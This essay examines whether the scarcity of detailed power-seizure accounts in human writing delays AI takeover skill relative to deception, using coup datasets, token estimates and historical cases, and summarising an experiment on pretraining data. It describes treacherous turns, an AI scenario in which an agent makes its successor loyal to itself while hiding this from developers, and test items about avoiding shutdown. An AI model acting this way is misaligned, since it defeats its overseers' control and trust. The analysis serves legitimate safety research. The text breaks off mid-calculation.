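# Does the Scarcity of Successful Power Seizures in Human Writing Limit What AI Can Learn About Takeover?

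## What is the scarcity argument, and what must be true for it to work?

According to the scarcity argument, AI systems will learn to deceive well long before they can take power. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn first from human writing, which is full of lying, persuasion and manipulation but contains far fewer detailed accounts of people who succeeded in taking over a country or an empire. If the argument is right, a system with bad aims would probably reveal them in some limited, survivable way before any system could do irreversible harm, and governments and companies would have time to react.

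In this debate, a power seizure means an actor gaining control of a state, a territory or some larger order against the will of those who held it. A takeover means one or more AI systems gaining control that humans cannot reverse. No takeover has happened, so arguments about it rely on analogy, and human power seizures are the closest one available.

### How language models learn

The first stage of training is pretraining. Developers collect a very large body of text and cut it into tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then looks up the token that really came next and computes a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it:

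loss = −ln(p)

The penalty is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, and 3.0 if it gave only 0.05. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly so that the penalty would have been smaller, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

Nobody specifies what the model should learn during training. It learns whatever lowers the penalty for wrong predictions, including a good deal about deceit. For example, a model can better predict the next line of a novel in which a swindler is talking to a widow if it tracks what the swindler knows, what the widow believes, and how the swindler is manipulating her.

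The average penalty also explains why scarcity might matter. If a fraction *f* of the tokens concern some subject, the average is

*f* × (loss on that subject) + (1 − *f*) × (loss on everything else).

Take a subject that fills one millionth of the text. A model that predicts it dreadfully, with a penalty of 10 where 2 was possible, raises its average by 0.000008. Training has very little reason to correct the fault. (The sum leaves out one thing: the same internal numbers serve every subject, so improvement on one kind of text may carry over to another. Researchers call this transfer.)

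Reinforcement learning follows pretraining. The model acts, something scores the result, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Given a programming problem, a model can write many attempts, run each against a set of tests, and learn from those that pass. It needs a reliable way to recognise success, but no worked solution to copy. Chess programs that learn through self-play, improving by competing against copies of themselves, are the most extreme example. Self-play suits chess because checkmate is easy to check, so the program can generate as much experience as its computers can handle.

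When people provide the score, training can reward deception directly. Suppose a company trains a news feed to show stories its readers will label "unbiased". Readers can label a story only by how it looks to them, so the system learns what looks unbiased to each kind of reader, even while it is still quite crude. Takeover has no such convenient score, because a rater can tell at once whether an answer pleased her, but not whether a plan for gaining control of a country would work.

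The scarcity argument is about takeover skill, the ability to plan and carry out a takeover. This skill requires understanding the world accurately enough to see what holding power would make possible, and being able to act on that understanding over a long period. It is separate from the wish to take over and from the access and resources a takeover would need. A retired general may know very well how to run a campaign but have no army and not want one. The argument therefore has no bearing on what an AI wants, or on how many bank accounts, machines and human helpers people choose to give it.

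### Why the order of abilities matters

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and pursues its own ends once it is too strong to stop. *Treacherous Turn*, a reference entry on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, traces this change in behavior to two thresholds that an agent can cross without changing its aims. The first is the point at which the agent can get more by force than by trade and cooperation. The second is the point at which its operators can no longer shut it down or change its goals. Until then, the agent benefits from appearing friendly, and afterward it no longer needs to.

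The AI researcher Ben Goertzel objected in 2016 that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to acquire human values than to fake them, since "maintaining a web of lies rapidly gets very complicated". His objection led to the idea of the sordid stumble, in which an AI with bad aims reveals them before it can hide them. According to *Treacherous Turn*, whether a stumble or successful deception is more likely depends on how common deception is, how complex and fragile human values are, and how easily training produces robust ability compared with robust good aims. A stumble is less likely if many tasks reward general competence but few reward having exactly the goals a human has.

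In a sordid stumble, an AI shows bad aims before it can conceal them, whereas in a treacherous turn it can conceal them before it can win. The scarcity argument fits neither scenario neatly, because its supporters accept that AI will learn to lie early. They therefore cannot use Goertzel's reason for expecting a warning, which was that faking is hard. There may not even be clumsy early lies to catch. The imaginary news feed above, for example, goes from slightly misleading to very misleading by doing more of what it did on its first day.

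Instead of a stumble, the scarcity argument offers a long period in which AI systems can lie but cannot seize power, and in which people may catch them lying. Bostrom's scenario contains the same period, but his AI behaves well throughout it.

### The argument in five steps

Set out in order, the argument runs as follows. "Misaligned" means having aims that the makers of the system did not intend.

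1. Human writing is rich in deception and poor in detailed, successful seizures of power.
2. A model's skill at something follows the supply of examples of it.
3. Nothing else supplies takeover skill.
4. So takeover skill arrives later than deceptive skill.
5. So misaligned systems will fail visibly before any of them can take over.

Whether the opening premise is true depends on what one counts. A lie can fit in a sentence, whereas a power seizure may take years and fill a shelf of biographies. Scholars keep lists of coups, but an entry in a list doesn't explain how the plotters succeeded. The premise also depends heavily on the words "detailed" and "successful". Without "successful", the record would also include failed plots and inquests into why they failed, and people often learn from others' failures.

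For the scarcity argument to work, the premise that skill follows examples must mean that a model's skill at taking power depends on how many examples it has read of the whole process, from first plan to final control. This is a stronger claim than that models tend to be better at things they have read more about, which few would dispute. If taking power instead consists mostly of bargaining, recruiting, budgeting, keeping secrets and judging what rivals intend, then what matters is the amount of writing about those activities, which is plentiful.

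The premise that nothing else supplies takeover skill is the easiest to challenge, because one workable alternative is enough to defeat it. The skill might also come from practice in simulated contests, feedback from real work, or general reasoning applied to an unfamiliar problem. A defender of the premise has to rule out each of these, or at least show that each is slow.

Even if AIs acquire takeover skill late, they will not necessarily make visible failed attempts first. *The bullseye framework*, an essay that argues against AI doom, describes a "warning shot regime", in which an AI wants to conquer the world and is plotting to do so but lacks the ability. If it attacks anyway, it loses. People then learn to recognise its plan and tighten monitoring and regulation, which makes later attempts less likely to succeed. This sequence requires a weak AI to attack instead of waiting, and the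 scarcity of written examples gives it no reason to attack early.

### A strong version and a weak one

People who make the scarcity argument do not always separate two conclusions that require very different things to be true. The strong conclusion is that AI cannot learn takeover skill at all by present methods. The weak conclusion is that it can, but later than it learns to deceive.

Let *D* be the date at which models can reliably mislead the people overseeing them, and *T* the date at which they have takeover skill. The strong version means that *T* never comes unless developers find a different way of building AI. The weak version means only that *T* is later than *D*. That alone is worth little, since a gap of two weeks would satisfy it. For the delay to protect anyone, the requirement is

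*T* − *D* > *R*

where *R* is the time people need to notice a failure, agree on what they have seen, and do something about it. For legislation, *R* runs to months at the very least and more plausibly to years. It also includes the time lost to misreading. A feeble early attempt may look like an ordinary software fault, in which case engineers will train the behaviour away and nobody will treat it as a warning.

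The strong version of the argument requires that an AI cannot learn to take over without examples of complete takeovers, and that every alternative source of the skill fails. A single working alternative refutes it. The weak version allows for alternatives, as long as an AI learns takeover from them more slowly than it learns deception from reading. This makes the weak version much easier to defend, but its conclusion is about speed, and nobody can infer that speed from the written record. Two people could agree on every fact about the record and still disagree about whether the gap will last ten years or ten weeks.

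Another form of the weak version concerns whether AI can carry out a long plan, rather than what it has read. Its supporters accept that a chatbot could form strong attachments with large numbers of people and ask each for small favours. They think it would struggle to make those favours add up over months to one long-range goal without anybody noticing and stopping it. They expect AI to cause serious disasters, perhaps several, before it can manage a takeover. Others answer that AI systems have lately been getting better at planning fast, and that a takeover may need a great deal of competent, persistent work but nothing conceptually new. Evidence about how well AI systems can sustain such work has to come from watching them do long tasks.

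### How would an AI learn to manage people?

An early form of the argument appeared in 2022 debates over takeover scenarios, as part of a broader complaint that such scenarios skip the practical difficulties. Two of these difficulties were about the physical world. Research depends on instruments, data and institutions as well as clever researchers, and advanced weapons take years to build. The F-35 fighter, for example, took about fifteen years to go from initial design to production at scale. The third difficulty was about people, and it is the one that matters for what AI can learn.

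An AI without a body would need human helpers, probably a great many. Napoleon, Genghis Khan and Hitler shaped the world largely because huge numbers of people followed their orders, and on the sceptical account they won that following through personal presence, speeches and past achievements. An AI that communicates by text or video would struggle to inspire the same loyalty. It could work through a human front man, but then it would depend on him. If it paid people instead, governments could freeze its accounts.

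The question of how an AI could be trained in social skills underlay these problems. Humans learn these skills through years of dealing with one another, and many intelligent people never acquire much of them. Reinforcement learning seemed ill suited to teaching them. The sceptics therefore objected to a habit they saw in the literature of defining an advanced AI as having these skills and then building a takeover story on that definition.

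Defenders of the scenarios gave two answers. The first, an empirical one, was that future systems will get the skill from reading the whole internet and talking with millions of people over several months. The second was that a system that generalises well to new tasks will generalise to this one too, and that one that generalises poorly hardly deserves to be called a general intelligence.

The second answer comes close to the habit the sceptics were complaining about, because it is about what to call a system that can manage people, not when anyone will build one. The empirical answer is better, though it applies more closely to influencing individuals than to managing groups. Conversation with millions of people provides a vast amount of practice in influencing them one at a time. Managing large numbers of people also means dealing with followers who talk to each other, compare the promises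 they have received, form factions and change sides. A chat with a single user contains little of that. It also doesn't usually show what the user did a month later, which is the result a manager would most want to know.

Defenders had historical precedent for the front man. Many people without titles have ruled through the loyalty of those who held them. Some of these rulers lost everything when the titleholders stopped listening to them, and others did not.

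The defenders also conceded that nobody has built a science of takeover, which helps the scarcity argument. There is military science, the study of how to win elections, and some research, including a few books, on how people seize power in dictatorships. But there is no general study of how agents among other agents gather influence and reach large goals over long periods, so a model would have no textbook on the subject to learn from. Whether the separate literatures are enough depends on the tight reading of the premise about examples.

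### Is there a corpus of successful plans?

In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book warning that humanity would almost certainly die out if anyone built superintelligent AI soon. Superintelligent means far better than humans at nearly every intellectual task. Some readers responded with a more technical form of the scarcity argument, asking where such a system would get its training.

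The sceptical case begins with how existing systems learned. Language models had an immense store of text. Chess programs had less data but could generate games to learn from, because the rules determine who won. A system that devises plans for open-ended goals in the real world has neither advantage. A goal is open-ended when any action, event or counter-move, from any source, may decide the result. A chess program will never try to win by paying someone to drug its opponent, because that move does not exist in the game it learned. Defeating humanity is an open-ended goal in this full sense, with no fixed set of moves.

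The sceptics see two ways developers could produce the missing experience, and reject both. The first is to run real experiments, but these are slow. Running a company on some business plan for three months yields a single result, and in one version of the argument, developers would need a quadrillion cases. The second is to simulate the world and test plans inside the simulation. This would require a model of the world good enough to predict how any plan would turn out, and developers who had such a model would already have most of the ability they were trying to create.

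The main reply to the scarcity argument is that the corpus contains everything people have recorded about plans, including histories, memoirs, fiction, and arguments over why one plan worked and another failed. Any plan a person could think of without a new experimental discovery is either already in the corpus or follows from what is there.

The sceptics count as examples only plans that someone carried out and whose results are known, while their opponents also count discussions. A good discussion may be as useful as many bare results, because it gives reasons, and reasons apply to new cases. But it may also be wrong, and a historian who misjudges why a regime fell isn't corrected the way a chess player is by losing. The opponents' reply refutes the claim that a model has nothing to learn from, but it doesn't establish how well reading about plans prepares a model to carry one out.

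The sceptics pose too stark a choice about simulation, because human planners do not have a complete model of the world either. They use a rough one, act, watch what happens and revise. Companies already sell AI systems that form and revise plans in this way, which produces new training material. Some of these systems also control money and can pay people to act for them.

A common rejoinder is that the idea of having an opponent drugged is already in a chatbot's training text, and the chatbot can't carry it out because it can only put words on a screen. In the terms used above, that is a limit on access. If the rejoinder is correct, a chatbot may be more skilled at takeover than its behaviour suggests, and connecting it to more tools could close the gap without any further learning.

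A harder disagreement is over what each side may assume. Opponents of the argument ask what could resist an army of minds, each no better than the cleverest humans, working in parallel at high speed for what would feel to them like thousands of years. Supporters agree that such an army could do impressive things, but object that opponents are assuming such a system is possible, which is the point in dispute. Supporters also accept that their argument applies only to the present method of training large neural networks on large amounts of data, and that it would weaken if AI systems began to reach the same level of performance with much less data.

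## How much has been written about lying, and how much about seizing power?

The scarcity argument starts from the premise that human writing contains many examples of deception but few detailed accounts of successful power seizures. Hardly anyone would dispute the claim about deception, because lies appear in almost every kind of text, but the claim about power is harder to judge. Scholars have counted hundreds of coups, uprisings and empires, and whether these are relevant examples depends on what one expects an AI to attempt.

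### Lies and their results on the same page

*Interpreting the Learning of Deceit*, an essay about detecting dishonesty inside language models, estimates that a model's training text contains many millions of examples of lying. The essay also reports that an early ChatGPT model, when asked to lie about the location of the Eiffel Tower, answered that it stands in the heart of Antarctica, among penguins. The lie was unconvincing, but the model had clearly learned what a lie is.

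Accounts of lying are more plentiful than accounts of seizing power, and they also often give the liar's aim, the exact wording and the result within a few pages. In *Othello*, Iago tells the audience that he means to ruin Othello, then lies to him, and Othello begins to believe it. Novels do the same through a narrator who reports what a character is hiding, and ordinary dialogue does it when one speaker catches another lying.

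Legal writing is even more explicit. To find someone liable for deceit, a common-law court must establish what he said, that he knew it was false or did not care whether it was true, that he intended the victim to rely on it, that the victim did rely on it, and what the victim lost. Reports of fraud cases therefore describe many lies and identify the parts of each. Banks and police also publish warnings that reprint scam messages and explain why a frightened customer would obey them.

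Sales manuals pair each objection a customer might raise with a reply. Most of this is persuasion rather than lying, though both depend on knowing what the listener wants. Mail-order advertisers counted the replies to different versions of a letter, so books about their trade can report which wording worked. Propaganda is less informative because historians can seldom tell how many readers believed a leaflet, even when they can compare it with the orders of the office that produced it.

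The clearest examples of lying come from games. In Werewolf, also called Mafia, a few players secretly belong to a hostile side and try to talk the others into eliminating one another. People play it in writing on internet forums, often over several days, and everyone learns the players' true roles by the end. Readers of the transcript can then mark which statements were false, who believed them and who won.

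The shortness of lies also helps because a model in training reads text in stretches of limited length. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) used stretches of 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words, for most of its models' training. An account of a swindle fits easily into one stretch. A history of a revolution might fill more than sixty, so a decision in chapter two would seldom appear in the same stretch as its consequence in chapter nine. The paper later lengthened the stretch to 16,384 tokens, and commercial models can take in much more, so this limitation is shrinking.

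The record of deception also has gaps. An undiscovered lie looks like a true statement, so a model learns mostly from liars who were caught. Long deceptions are also much rarer in writing than short ones. According to *Interpreting the Learning of Deceit*, a liar who deceives someone over an extended period has to invent plausible lies, preferably work out how the victim thinks, and keep the false story consistent and separate from what he really believes. Spies' memoirs describe people doing this for years, but such memoirs are few compared with the millions of one-line lies.

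Human liars have also never faced the checks that an AI developer can run. A developer can ask the same model the same question a thousand times, change one word, and compare the answers. It can also look for signs of dishonesty in the model's internal activity. The abundance of written lies is therefore good evidence that models will learn to fool ordinary people in conversation, but weaker evidence about when they will be able to mislead their overseers reliably, which is the date the scarcity argument depends on.

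The essay gives another reason why a large stock of examples matters. When human ratings reward deceit, a model that had to invent it would do so slowly, and its early attempts would probably be clumsy enough to catch. But the model has already learned flattery and false sincerity from people, so reinforcement learning only has to make them more frequent. Without a comparable stock of takeover habits, a model would have to build them up more slowly, as the scarcity argument predicts.

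### Counting coups and uprisings

Coups are the best-counted power seizures. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive. They count an attempt as successful if its leaders hold power for at least seven days. They found 457 attempts, of which 227 succeeded.

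Powell and Thyne have kept their list of coup attempts up to date. A statistical study of why coups happen, *coups and regimes*, uses the version that runs to 2023. It lists 491 attempts, and 245 of them (49.9%) succeeded. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) likewise gives a total of more than 490 since 1950. Powell and Thyne added an attempt in Niger on August 29, 2026, and announced that larger updates in the following weeks would lead to substantial revisions.

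Another list, the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois, is more than twice as long. It records 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026: 472 realized coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. Of the coups that were launched, 54% succeeded. Counting conspiracies as attempts lowers the rate to 41%.

The gap between the lists comes partly from rules about what to include. Powell and Thyne leave out plots and rumours, because newspapers often ignore them and governments have reasons to invent them. They merged fourteen earlier lists, which gave them 1,259 alleged coups, and accepted only 450. They found no evidence that anything had happened in 171 cases, and in another 167 nobody had openly tried to take control.

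Coups are also a narrow kind of seizure, since by definition the people who carry them out already hold a place in the state, such as a colonel who commands troops. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2026) found that soldiers led most coups from 1950 to 2020 and civilians led only a small number. The record of coups is therefore mostly about how people decided to use access they already had, and much less about how an outsider might gain it.

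Outsiders appear in the data on mass campaigns. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, Erica Chenoweth (2020) counts 628 campaigns between 1900 and 2019 to remove a national leadership or win territorial independence. Of these, 325 relied overwhelmingly on nonviolent methods such as strikes and demonstrations, and 303 involved organized armed resistance. Among the 565 that had ended, about 51% of the nonviolent campaigns and 26% of the violent ones succeeded outright, meaning they brought down the government or won independence within a year of their peak. If the finished campaigns were split about evenly between the two kinds, roughly 220 succeeded.

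The Ash Center's *Nonviolent and Violent Campaigns and Outcomes (NAVCO) Data Project*, a later version of these data, covers 627 mobilizations from 1900 to 2021. It has one fewer entry than Chenoweth's count despite covering two more years, so the researchers have evidently reclassified some older cases. No total in this field is exact, but the disputes are too small to reduce hundreds of cases to a few.

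Someone trying to work out why coups succeed has about 245 successes to compare with 246 failures, which is a convenient balance. But the sample mostly leaves out plans that people considered and dropped, which might teach as much as the ones they carried out. As *coups and regimes* points out, plotters risk prison, exile or death, so they tend to act only when their chances look good. Coup attempts occur in only about 4% of country-years, a country-year being one country observed for one year.

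Scholars have also tried to explain these events. Edward Luttwak published *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook* in 1969, and Gregor Ferguson published a "practical manual" on the same subject in 1987. Samuel Finer's *The Man on Horseback* covers soldiers in politics, Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* examines why some military coups succeed and others fail, and Jeff Goodwin's *No Other Way Out* is about revolutions. There are many more books on the history of conquest. Defenders of takeover scenarios once conceded that only a "few books" were available, which looks like an underestimate.

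The literature on coups is large, but scholars still do not agree on what causes them. *coups and regimes* counts around a hundred causes that researchers have proposed. One team tested 66 of them in three million combinations. A model trained on all of this would learn many possible explanations but would have little help in choosing among them.

### From one country to the whole world

The larger the seizure of power, the fewer examples there are. IROWS's *Empire/State Size Data*, which draws on the work of the scholar Rein Taagepera and others and goes back to 4500 BCE, lists 108 empires, including 28 in South Asia, 24 in East Asia and 12 in Europe.

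The number of separate cases among these depends on where one historical state ends and another begins. Book and Sword's *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera's Lists of Largest Empires* (2020) observes that scholars treat Rome and Byzantium as one state, but each Chinese or Mongol dynasty as a separate one. Counting successive dynasties as one state would reduce the total, probably into the dozens. A list of empires is also an imperfect count of power seizures, because it includes some rulers who inherited most of their territory or gained it by marriage, and leaves out would-be conquerors who never acquired an empire.

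| Scale of the seizure | Recorded cases | Successes | What there is to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coups against national governments, 1950–2023 | 491 attempts | 245 | Anything from a newspaper paragraph to shelves of books |
| Mass campaigns against a government or for independence, 1900–2019 | 628, of which 565 had ended | About 220 | News reports, memoirs, comparative studies |
| Large empires since 4500 BCE | Dozens to about a hundred | All of them, since failures are not on the list | Very large histories, but few surviving plans |
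| Control of the whole world | None | None | Histories of people who wanted it, and fiction |
| Any of these by an AI | None | None | Fiction and forecasts |

Both sides of the scarcity argument can cite this table, because it has hundreds of examples at the top and none at the bottom. They disagree about which row resembles what an AI would have to do. The coup row would be very relevant if an AI could gain lasting control by first taking over one well-armed country, but if it had to defeat every government at roughly the same time, nothing in the table would be similar.

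The empty rows support the scarcity argument less than they appear to, because humans lacked those examples too. Genghis Khan had no earlier Mongol empire to copy. Every conqueror who went further than his predecessors did so without an example at that scale, so the lack of one does not by itself make such a conquest impossible, though it may have made success slower or less likely.

The premise also compares lies of every size, down to a single sentence, with only the largest seizures of power. Deception has no clear examples at that scale either, because nobody has ever deceived all of humanity for years about something that mattered to everyone. At the smallest scale, the imbalance in favour of lying is much smaller. Newspapers and company histories contain many accounts of people who pushed out a chairman, captured a party branch or took over a family firm. These aren't power seizures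 in the debate's sense, because no state or territory changed hands, but the people involved also had to win allies and act before their rivals did.

### A library in a very large corpus

How much text does all this come to? No one can look it up, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose that there are 500 coups to read about and that each has 20 book-lengths of text, counting books, chapters, articles, news reports and web pages together. Suppose also that a book is 130,000 tokens long, or just under 100,000 words. Then the total is

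500 × 20 × 130,000 = 1.3 billion tokens.

If the model's whole training corpus holds 15 trillion tokens, the share that deals with coups is

1.3 billion ÷ 15 trillion ≈ 0.009%.

Coups account for about one token in 11,500, so predicting text about them well does little to lower the average penalty in training. But those 1.3 billion tokens would fill 10,000 books, more than any plotter in history has studied. Reading one a day would take 27 years.

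The assumption of 20 book-lengths per coup is the least reliable, because the amount written varies so much from case to case. The 1973 coup in Chile has far more, while an unsuccessful revolt in a small country in the 1960s may have a few paragraphs in the foreign press. With 5 book-lengths per coup instead of 20, the total drops to 325 million tokens, or 2,500 books. Most books about a coup also spend many pages on the country's earlier history and on what the new government did. If only a tenth of the text in the original 10,000 books covers how the plotters planned and acted, the equivalent of 1,000 books remains.

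Doubling the training data by adding text on other subjects halves the share that is about seizing power but leaves the amount unchanged. This could make a model relatively worse at the subject if its skill depends on the share, but not if its skill depends on how much relevant text it has read. People who make the scarcity argument are usually vague about which they mean.

Rarer events can also have more written about them. The table has fewer empires than coups, but quite possibly more has been written about the empires. If each of the 108 empires had 200 book-lengths of text, which seems low for Rome and high for many others, the total would be 2.8 billion tokens, about twice the estimate for coups.

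Ten million examples of lying, each with 300 tokens of surrounding text, would come to 3 billion tokens, only a little more than twice the coup library. Ten million is probably far too low, given how many novels, scripts and online arguments a large corpus contains, so the true gap in volume is probably wider. Volume is still a poor measure of the difference, because the coup library retells the same 500 cases many times, while each of the ten million lies is a separate case with its own circumstances and outcome.

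A reader can learn from twenty historians who disagree about why a president fell, because they bring up different facts and weigh them differently. But they are all still explaining one event. If one president survived by luck and another fell by luck, more writing about those two events won't reveal it. Statistical studies of coups face the same limit, which may be one reason they have proposed many causes but confirmed few.

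### Why the accounts are thin where a planner needs them

People who plan coups try not to leave records, and much of what they say to one another is never written down. *coups and regimes* explains that they work in small, tightly knit groups to limit leaks and cannot recruit openly. If they fail, some of what they said may come out at a trial, where the accused have strong reasons to lie and the prosecutors may too, while plotters who win can write the history themselves. The record is also less complete because of survivorship bias and because people seldom or never write down tacit knowledge.

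Some of the record of coup plots is false. Powell and Thyne quote the political scientist Harvey Kebschull, who warned that an alleged plot may be "deliberately contrived nonsense" that a regime spreads to justify emergency rule or suppressing a particular group. News archives used to train a model present the government's announcement in the same sober prose as a report of a real conspiracy. Specialists may expose the fabrication years later, but often in an academic article that fewer people copy and quote.

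Even the datasets, the most careful part of the record, give little more than a country, a date and an outcome, and sometimes the type of conspirator. Powell and Thyne searched dozens of sources for these details, and 77% of the sources they list are from the *New York Times*. News reports rarely show what the plotters knew the evening before, which alternatives they rejected, or who nearly changed sides.

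Another problem is that success means different things for coups and AI takeovers. A coup counts as successful if its leaders hold power for seven days, whereas an AI takeover means control that humans cannot reverse. The leaders of the 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev held out for three days, so it failed by the seven-day standard. Other coups met that standard, but their leaders lost power soon after. Bolivia had eleven successful coups between 1950 and 1984, about one every three years, so its governments often failed to keep power. A model could learn from such cases how a government falls but learn little about how the new government can avoid being replaced. Empires provide better evidence about holding power, but they held it under conditions that have mostly disappeared.

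Hindsight distorts explanations of why regimes fall. Chenoweth notes that observers tend to see a regime such as Omar al-Bashir's in Sudan as immovable until a movement topples it, then say it was weak all along. A historian who knows the ending can pick out the quarrels and shortages that led to it, but someone planning in advance would have seen the same problems in many countries where the regime survived.

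Training text can partly correct for hindsight, because it includes newspapers, diplomatic cables and forecasts that record what people expected before an event, as well as later reports of what happened. A model trained on both could learn how often confident judgments about a regime turned out to be wrong. But next-token prediction may not teach this, since the forecast and the outcome are usually in different documents.

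Accounts of mass campaigns suffer less from secrecy than accounts of coups, because a campaign has to explain itself in public to attract large numbers of people. Chenoweth describes international organizations whose explicit purpose is to spread knowledge of how nonviolent resistance works. But governments can study the same history, and they seem to have adapted. Since 2010, fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions and 8% of violent ones have succeeded. Chenoweth attributes most of the decline to changes in the movements, which have become smaller and rely too heavily on demonstrations. Whatever the cause, older successes may be a poor guide to what would work now.

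The complaint that accounts of power seizures lack detail is therefore stronger than the complaint that there are too few of them. Thousands of books describe hundreds of successful seizures, but most explain why a government was vulnerable better than they show how somebody recognised and used the opportunity.

### Takeovers that never happened

Machine takeovers are common in fiction. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, manufactured workers revolt and destroy humanity, and novels and films have repeated the idea ever since. Writers on AI risk have added forecasts and scenarios, some of them very detailed. *AI 2027*, for example, describes a system called Agent-4 that secretly works to make its successor loyal to itself instead of its developers, and acts more cautiously so that worried staff will not find proof.

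Nobody has tested these plans. In a story, the author decides whether the guard notices, and can make him look away if the machine needs to win. Drama also distorts the odds, because a quick, quiet victory for the machine would end a film too early. People who write serious scenarios try to avoid such devices, and readers criticise steps that seem implausible, but that doesn't test whether the plans would work.

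Pretraining data contains a lot of writing about AI. Tice and colleagues built a filter to remove discussion of AI from a general web corpus, along with passages that portray intelligent non-human characters negatively, such as the murderous computer HAL 9000. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, about a thousand times the share estimated above for coups. The filter was deliberately broad, so most of what it caught was presumably ordinary talk about technology, unrelated to takeover.

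The researchers used the filter to test whether such writing changes how models behave. They trained language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable internal numbers that training sets), which is small by current standards. Each model was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality material. One model received the ordinary text and another the filtered text. Two more received the ordinary text plus artificial documents, which made up about 1% of the total. For one of these models, the documents showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and for the other, behaving well.

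To measure the effect, the researchers wrote 4,174 questions with help from Claude Opus 4.5, based on articles and textbooks about AI safety. Each question described a situation and offered two actions, one of which was misaligned but useful to an AI with its own aims, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. The passage about Agent-4 became a question about whether a model designing its successor should make it follow the official goals, or make it loyal to the model's own values while appearing to comply.

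On the questions from articles, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the filtered model 31%. Adding stories of bad AI behaviour raised the rate to 51%, while adding stories of good behaviour lowered it to 9%. The artificial documents covered situations similar to those in these questions, so the researchers also used questions from textbooks, for which they had written no documents. On those questions, the stories of good behaviour cut the rate from 40% to 6%, and the stories of bad behaviour left it at 40%.

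The effect persisted after further training turned the models into assistants. When the researchers told the assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on the good stories chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. After this further training, even the model trained on the bad stories chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary model, possibly because earlier exposure to bad behaviour made it easier to train away.

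In another version of the experiment, Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding only about 500 million tokens of artificial documents, all during the last tenth of the models' initial training. That is less than half the size of the coup library estimated above, though the documents matched the test far more closely than histories of coups would match any real decision.

These results show which choices a model tends to make and offer no evidence about its skill at takeover. The questions supplied both plans and asked the model to pick one. A model that picks the deceptive plan for its successor has not shown that it could design the successor or hide what it was doing for a week. The researchers write that their "metrics reflect propensities rather than execution." Their models were too weak for tests that involve long tasks and the use of tools.

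Many of the good stories describe an AI that considers the misaligned action and then decides against it. The model trained on them had therefore been given more text about such actions than the ordinary model, but chose them far less often. On seven tests of general ability, including mathematics, reasoning and factual recall, models trained on the good stories scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average than the ordinary one. None of those tests measured planning against opponents, so they don't show whether stories of AI takeover teach strategy. To test that, researchers would have to train models with and without such stories and then have them compete for power in a setting where the rules, rather than an author, determine who wins.

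## How did people who seized power learn to do it?

A common reply to the scarcity argument is that people have seized power after reading far less about it than a large language model has, so a shortage of written examples can hardly be what holds a model back. Whether this reply works depends on what those people had read, what they had practised, and how much either contributed to their success.

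### Two well-documented cases

Napoleon Bonaparte read a great deal as a junior artillery officer, and some of his notebooks from the late 1780s survive. They cover Plato's *Republic*, the ancient empires, the history of England and the European colonies. He also studied recent French writing on tactics and artillery. None of this explained how an officer might take over France, but he knew that Caesar and Cromwell had done something similar elsewhere. On the second day of his coup, he complained to a chamber of deputies that people were comparing him to both men.

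Napoleon also had ten years of practice in politics and command. In 1792 he won a disputed election to a senior post in a Corsican volunteer battalion, after his supporters went to a rival's house and forcibly removed one of the election officials. A year later he lost a struggle with the island's leader, and his family had to flee. In 1795 he commanded troops who put down a royalist rising in Paris. In Italy he led an army, negotiated with Austria, set up a republic and founded newspapers that praised him.

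The coup of November 1799 still went badly. Its chief planner, Emmanuel Sieyès, was a member of the government who wanted a general as a partner. He had first favoured Barthélemy Joubert, who died in battle that August. On the second day of the coup, Napoleon spoke poorly to one chamber, then walked into the other, where deputies jostled him and shouted for his arrest as an outlaw. Soldiers had to pull him out. His brother Lucien, who happened to be presiding over that chamber, stalled the vote, then went outside and told the troops that deputies with daggers were terrorising the rest. The troops cleared the hall. Within five weeks Napoleon had outmanoeuvred Sieyès as well.

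Vladimir Lenin's reading was more directly about insurrection. He studied what Marx and Engels had written about the revolutions of 1848 and the Paris Commune of 1871, and in 1905 he wrote an introduction to a Russian translation of a Commune general's advice on street fighting. He took notes on Clausewitz during the First World War. Shortly before the October Revolution, he sent his colleagues a list of rules for insurrection that he credited to Marx, though Engels had written the original. The revolutions behind those rules had mostly failed, as had the Commune and the Russian revolution of 1905, which Lenin had lived through.

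Lenin had spent more than twenty years organising, editing newspapers and fighting rivals inside his own movement, but this didn't give him much foresight. In January 1917 he told an audience in Zurich that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles of the coming revolution. Within weeks, an uprising he had no part in brought down the tsar. The German government then let him cross its territory to get home. In July his party half joined an armed protest that collapsed, and he went into hiding. Leon Trotsky and a committee of the Petrograd soviet ran most of the October operation, and Lenin reached their headquarters only once it was under way.

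These cases are strong evidence against the version of the scarcity argument in which an AI must read about many complete, successful takeovers before it can plan one. Neither man had many such examples to study, and Lenin learned mostly from defeats. A language model starts by learning from text, but the cases also suggest that reading taught both men less than their years of giving orders, making bargains and finding out whom they could trust.

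### Counting those who lost

The reply is also weak because it draws its examples from the winners. Many ambitious officers read Plutarch, many exiles read Marx, and about half of recorded coup attempts fail. If luck and position decided who won, the winners' biographies are poor evidence that anyone learned how to win.

Luck can easily look like skill. Suppose 1,000 equally able plotters each face five struggles, with a 50% chance of surviving each one. About 31 will survive all five. Biographers will look for whatever made those 31 special, even though they were no more able than the others.

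Now suppose skill matters a good deal. Of the 1,000 plotters, 100 are talented and win each struggle with probability 0.7, while the other 900 win with probability 0.5. The expected numbers of survivors are

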